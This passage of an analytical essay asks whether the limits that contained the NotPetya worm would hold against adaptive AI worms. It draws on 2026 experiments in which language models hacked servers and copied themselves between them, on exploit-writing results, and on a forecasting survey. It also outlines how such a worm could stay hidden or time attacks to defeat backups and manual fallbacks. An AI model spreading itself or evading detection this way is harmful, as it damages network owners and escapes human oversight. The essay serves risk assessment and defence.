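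| What the no-aims explanation says was missing from earlier worms | Chance it gave to bounded damage | Its probability after bounded damage | Its probability if there had been a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hostile operator with real resources | 40% | 31% | 86% |
| An operator who wants worldwide destruction | 80% | 47% | 67% |
| A program with its own aim | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The inputs are invented, and only the ratio between the two chances affects the result. People should choose that ratio before looking at the outcome, since it is easy to decide afterwards that one's favourite theory predicted bounded damage. Anyone who would have treated a catastrophe in 2017 as proof that aims matter has to accept that the absence of one is evidence against that view.

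If ten later attacks also had bounded outcomes, and the chance of each was again 80 per cent under one hypothesis and 90 per cent under the other, the figure would fall from 47 per cent to about 21. This calculation assumes that the attacks are independent tests, but the same group carried them out, largely against the same country, whose defenders were learning from each attack. And if Sandworm deliberately used programs that could not spread from company to company, the two hypotheses predict almost the same result, so the figure should stay close to 47 per cent.

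### Which versions survive

NotPetya most weakens the idea that earlier worms needed only a capable and hostile operator to do serious harm. Ukraine's experience in 2017 is evidence against it, as are the cyberattacks in the war since 2022, although most of those did not involve worms. Someone could defend the idea by saying that the GRU was never hostile enough, but they would then have to say how hostile an operator must be, which would make it a different explanation.

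NotPetya barely weakens the more careful version of the claim, that people who wish to do very great harm have seldom had the means, and even illustrates it. It gives no reason to think that a group with the GRU's abilities and a wish to harm everyone would have stopped at ten billion dollars in damage. It does give some reason to think that such a group would have met other obstacles, such as separate company networks, and would have needed a different design to get past them.

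NotPetya does not refute the claim that worms did little harm because the programs had no aims of their own, since NotPetya had none either. The argument's third step, that the absence of aims cannot be what kept worms from causing a catastrophe, therefore claims too much. NotPetya supports only the claim that a hostile operator is not enough to turn a worm into a catastrophe.

Boudry would have forecast NotPetya's outcome correctly, but the attack gives less support to his reason for calm, which is that defenders catch up in time. In 2017 most defenders were too late to make a difference. They did catch up over the following years, and the blocked wiper in Poland illustrates his point better than anything that happened on the day of NotPetya.

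## Which of these limits would hold against an AI system that adapts

NotPetya could use only the methods its makers built into it before release, so a machine that resisted all of them was safe. An AI system that devises new methods as it spreads could get past some of the obstacles that stopped NotPetya. However, it would need a powerful computer to run on, an obstacle NotPetya did not face. The best evidence comes from two experiments in 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves between test computers. During other tests that year, AI agents reached systems outside the test environment.

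### Two experiments with self-copying AI

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports 15 week-long runs of a worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The worm used an open-weight language model (one that anyone can download) small enough to run on a single graphics processor. On average, it took full control of 23 machines and launched working copies of itself on 20. Only 44 per cent of its attempts to break in succeeded, and about two-thirds of the failures came from faulty code. But when one copy failed, another could try the same machine in a different way.

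The researchers made the task easier in several ways. Every machine had at least one weakness, none ran antivirus or monitoring software, and each could connect to all the others. The model kept making mistakes when it tried to install copies of itself, so the researchers gave it tools to do this. They limited the worm in one way, by giving it no means of hiding.

The research group Palisade tested whether a model could break into a server and set up a complete, working model there. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the most successful open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, did this in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of such runs, compared with 6 per cent for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models installed a Qwen model because they had no access to their own files.

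In a further demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers had set up each machine with a suitable GPU and the address of the next target. Each server had one easily exploited flaw and no defences.

### Patching

Even a few missing patches can leave many computers open to a worm that can exploit many flaws. Suppose a firm has installed each patch on 97 per cent of its computers, and the missing patches are scattered at random. A worm with one exploit can enter 3 per cent of the computers, while a worm that can exploit any of twenty flaws can enter 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46 per cent. The real share would be smaller, because a computer that has missed one update has often missed others.

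The Toronto worm could also exploit flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. The researchers tested it on three such flaws, all made public in 2026, and let it read published information about them. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that reads security notices could therefore acquire new methods after its release.

Stronger models can also work very quickly. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, produced demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows. It produced the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. In 2017 companies had fifteen weeks to install the patch before NotPetya arrived.

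Patching a flaw still closes it to every attacker, human or AI. Every machine in the Toronto experiment had a flaw, so the results don't show how an adaptive worm would do on a well-maintained network.

### Divided networks

Even an adaptive AI system can't send data over a connection that doesn't exist. But the barriers inside companies usually have exceptions, such as a technician's computer that is allowed to connect to every department. NotPetya could use an exception only if one of its built-in methods happened to work there, whereas an adaptive system could search for exceptions.

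Neither experiment tested this. The Toronto researchers call their undivided network a worst case and recommend dividing networks as a defence. They also mention ARTEMIS, an AI system that outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a real organisation's network. ARTEMIS relied on large commercial models and did not copy itself, but its result suggests that AI can navigate a network that was not built for testing.

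The separation between companies, which confined NotPetya more than anything else, looks less secure. In Palisade's demonstration, the machines belonged to three different hosting providers, and the model broke in through flaws in websites. Companies make their websites reachable from the internet, so an adaptive worm could move between firms that have no other connection. The demonstration did not address how often it would succeed against properly defended websites.

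### Offline copies and manual work

An AI system can't erase a disconnected backup disk, but it might wait until somebody plugs the disk in. Suppose a firm has four backup systems and connects each for one week in four, roughly as Maersk's former technology chief has suggested. NotPetya, which destroyed its victims' data within about an hour, could have reached only one. A program that stayed hidden for four weeks could damage all four. The firm would need to keep some copies offline for longer than an intruder could stay hidden, and would lose more of its recent work if it had to restore from them.

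*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) gives an invented example of an attack on a paper fallback. A state orders an AI agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent breaks into the electoral commission's network, reads its documents, and learns that the commission prints the voter list a week before the vote. The agent then wipes the servers and backups eight days before the vote, when the list has not yet been printed.

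Human attackers could plan the same thing, but they would have to study each victim. An AI system could read the documents of hundreds of organisations and choose a different moment to attack each one. Even so, it could not stop people from working by hand. Dubber and Lazar recommend that power, water and other essential services keep ways of operating without computers. Some of the apparently manual work at Maersk depended on technology, since employees took orders over WhatsApp and Gmail, which a broader attack might also have disabled.

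### The attacker's self-restraint

An adaptive program could make an operator's restraint more effective. NotPetya could not distinguish a Ukrainian bank from Rosneft, but a program that can read documents could often work out whose network it was in and leave if instructed to. That would reduce accidental damage. It would also remove one of states' main reasons for not releasing worms, the fear that they will spread to allies or back home.

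Dubber and Lazar expect states to build autonomous cyberweapons for two reasons. Threatening another country's electricity, fuel or water is a powerful way to coerce it, and a weapon that could retaliate by itself, even after the government that built it was destroyed, could deter enemies from attacking. They think deterrence would particularly attract small states that can't afford nuclear weapons. When they wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous cyberweapon, so their forecast rests on states' incentives.

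The model's training can also restrain it. In Palisade's tests, one Qwen model refused the task in 77 of 124 runs. A smaller one never refused in 31 runs, so an operator whose model refused could switch to another. A commercial provider can block a customer who misuses its model, but it can't block a model that runs on stolen computers.

A reader of Boudry's essay suggested that AI systems bred for docility would keep much of that docility after going feral, as feral dogs keep many traits of domestic ones. That might apply to a system that escaped by accident, but it is less reassuring about one whose operator had told it to attack.

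### The computing power a model needs

A model like Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Running the model at a useful speed requires a GPU with enough memory to hold them. Few office computers have one, so a worm that needed such a GPU on every machine could not have spread through Maersk's laptops.

The Toronto researchers got around this by having the worm install the model on captured machines that had a suitable GPU. Copies on weaker machines sent prompts to that model and acted on its output, so even a small connected device could help the worm spread.

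The arrangement was slow because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. The worm took about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, whereas NotPetya spread through Maersk in seven minutes. The number of infected machines also rose fairly steadily at first, although more copies should have meant faster growth. Perhaps the copies had to share too few GPUs, or the remaining machines were harder to enter.

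Five days would be enough for a watchful company to respond. This worm was also easy to notice because it made unusual connections, added its own login keys to machines and repeatedly tried the same passwords. A better-designed worm could hide some of this. It could also use a model to work out a method slowly on a few machines, then spread with a fast, fixed program like NotPetya, without consulting the model at each step.

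Unreliable copying is another obstacle. A worm dies out if each copy produces fewer than one successor on average. In Palisade's test, the success rate of one of the larger Qwen models fell from 19 per cent on the first server to 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. At 9 per cent, a copy would have to attack about eleven suitable servers to produce one successor. Newer models will probably need fewer attempts, but they must still find servers with the right chips, which Palisade supplied in its test.

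### How each limit would fare

| Limit | Against a system that adapts | Evidence | What nobody tested in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Weakened | Success in 41 of 67 attempts on newly published flaws (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*) | A network with few or no missing patches |
| Divided networks | Weakened, especially between companies | A chain of break-ins through websites at three hosting providers (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*) | Internal barriers and well-defended websites |
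| Offline copies | Kept, if the copies stay offline long enough | Reasoning only: a program cannot reach a disconnected disk | Whether a worm could stay hidden until someone connected the disk |
| Manual work | Kept, but weaker if the attack is timed to defeat it | The invented election attack (Dubber and Lazar) | How long organisations could manage by hand |
| The attacker's self-restraint | Could become stronger or weaker | States' incentives (Dubber and Lazar); refusal rates from zero to 62 per cent among Qwen models (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*) | What real operators would do with such a program |
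| Computing power | A new limit, already weaker for small models | Five days to reach half of 33 machines (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*) | Whether a worm could find enough GPUs outside a laboratory |

### GovAI's survey

AI could also weaken the limits by helping more people build worms, even if the AI is not part of the worm itself. Halstead and Righetti studied this possibility in their survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters ("superforecasters") about worms that cannot rewrite themselves after release.

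The survey asked about "elite exploits", which take control of a machine over a network without any action by its user, give the attacker at least an administrator's powers, and work on more than ten million systems. Respondents had to assume that an AI with no safeguards, which anyone could download, enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. Halstead and Righetti put the number of such hackers at 10,000 to 100,000, so between 2,500 and 25,000 people would gain an ability that mainly states have now.

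| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | If AI provided this ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least 10 billion dollars, experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, experts | 15 billion dollars | 67 billion dollars |
| The same, superforecasters | 10 billion dollars | 33 billion dollars |

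The probability roughly tripled in both groups, and Halstead and Righetti summarise the rise in expected damage as two- to fivefold. The superforecasters' starting figure of 5 per cent is close to the historical rate of roughly 6 per cent a year, based on NotPetya being the only worm from 2009 to 2025 that the two researchers think cost about ten billion dollars.

The dollar figures are harder to believe. Halstead and Righetti themselves find the starting figures of 10 and 15 billion dollars implausible, because worms caused only about one billion dollars of damage a year over the same period. Very unlikely disasters may explain some of the difference. The median superforecaster put the chance of one to ten trillion dollars of damage at 0.1 per cent. If such a disaster cost five trillion, it would add five billion dollars a year to expected damage. People find it hard to distinguish a chance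 of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, but using one instead of the other here would change the total by billions of dollars a year.

The sample was also small. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had twenty-one participants, eight of them experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had seventeen, four of them experts. All the figures in the table come from the first wave. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents could not discuss their answers with one another, and nobody can ever score forecasts about a condition that was not met. The researchers advise readers to treat the results as rough guides to the size of the risk.

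### What Claude Mythos changed

The survey also took place before Claude Mythos. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this ability in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report's summary and main text differ by a year). Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look conservative.

They base this partly on a comparison using flaws in the Firefox web browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181. Mythos also built an exploit that took full control of computers running the FreeBSD operating system, without any action by a user. But FreeBSD runs on too few machines for that exploit to count as elite, and none of the other exploits Anthropic reported met all the conditions either.

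Anthropic tested its own model with experts and a large computing budget, so a moderately skilled hacker working alone might achieve much less. Still, Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that a freely downloadable version of a model like Mythos, without safeguards, would meet the survey's condition.

### AI on the defenders' side

The same abilities help defenders, and for a while they helped defenders more. In two weeks with Mozilla, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox. Fourteen were serious, equal to about a fifth of the number of serious flaws Mozilla had fixed in the previous year. The model was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, which favored defenders because they can repair a flaw without an exploit. Mythos reduced this advantage, though it also found thousands of unknown flaws for defenders to fix, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD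 for 27 years.

How much these repairs help depends partly on whether attackers find the same flaws as defenders. Suppose defenders have fixed half the flaws in a program and an attacker finds ten. If the two searches are independent, the chance that defenders have already fixed all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 per cent. If both sides use similar tools and find the same flaws in the same order, defenders may have already fixed all ten. Halstead and Righetti expect automation to make the searches more alike, but note that attackers could use different models or instructions.

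Repairs also reach users slowly. Halstead and Righetti think users now install 90 per cent of patches for widely used software within two weeks to three months, and AI may do little to shorten that delay. They therefore expect a powerful new model to increase the risk at first. After six to twelve months, the balance could shift towards defenders, as programs their makers have tested with AI replace older ones. The Toronto researchers suggest companies could adapt the experimental worm to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks, including those that no software patch can fix, such as weak passwords.

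Giving defenders a head start is one way to get through the dangerous period. The survey asked about a plan to give four large software companies and three groups of vetted security researchers an unrestricted model four months before everyone else. It also asked about keeping a model on its maker's servers and training it to refuse requests for exploits. The median respondent in both groups of respondents thought either policy would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

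Several respondents doubted that four months was enough to fix so many flaws, and some thought open release afterwards would undo most of the benefit. Refusals would mainly stop less skilled attackers, since a state might steal the model and remove its safeguards. They would also hinder honest security researchers. Anthropic chose a form of early access for Mythos, initially offering it to about 150 vetted organisations.

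Boudry expects well-behaved AI systems to hunt down rogue ones. He acknowledges a precedent that counts against this, since humans, a uniquely intelligent species, drove many large animals to extinction. But he argues that those animals had no protectors as intelligent as humans, whereas rogue AI systems would have to compete with well-behaved ones. That is a good reason to doubt that a rogue system would win everywhere, provided the defending systems are about as capable and people use them.

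A lawful defender, though, needs the owner's permission to enter a machine, while a worm can enter any machine it manages to break into. A small firm with no AI protection could remain infected for months and serve as a base for attacks on others. But defenders can use far more computing power than a worm can steal unnoticed, and they know their own networks. Neither of the 2026 experiments tested an AI defender against the attacking model. The Toronto researchers plan to publish their test network, which would let others run that test.
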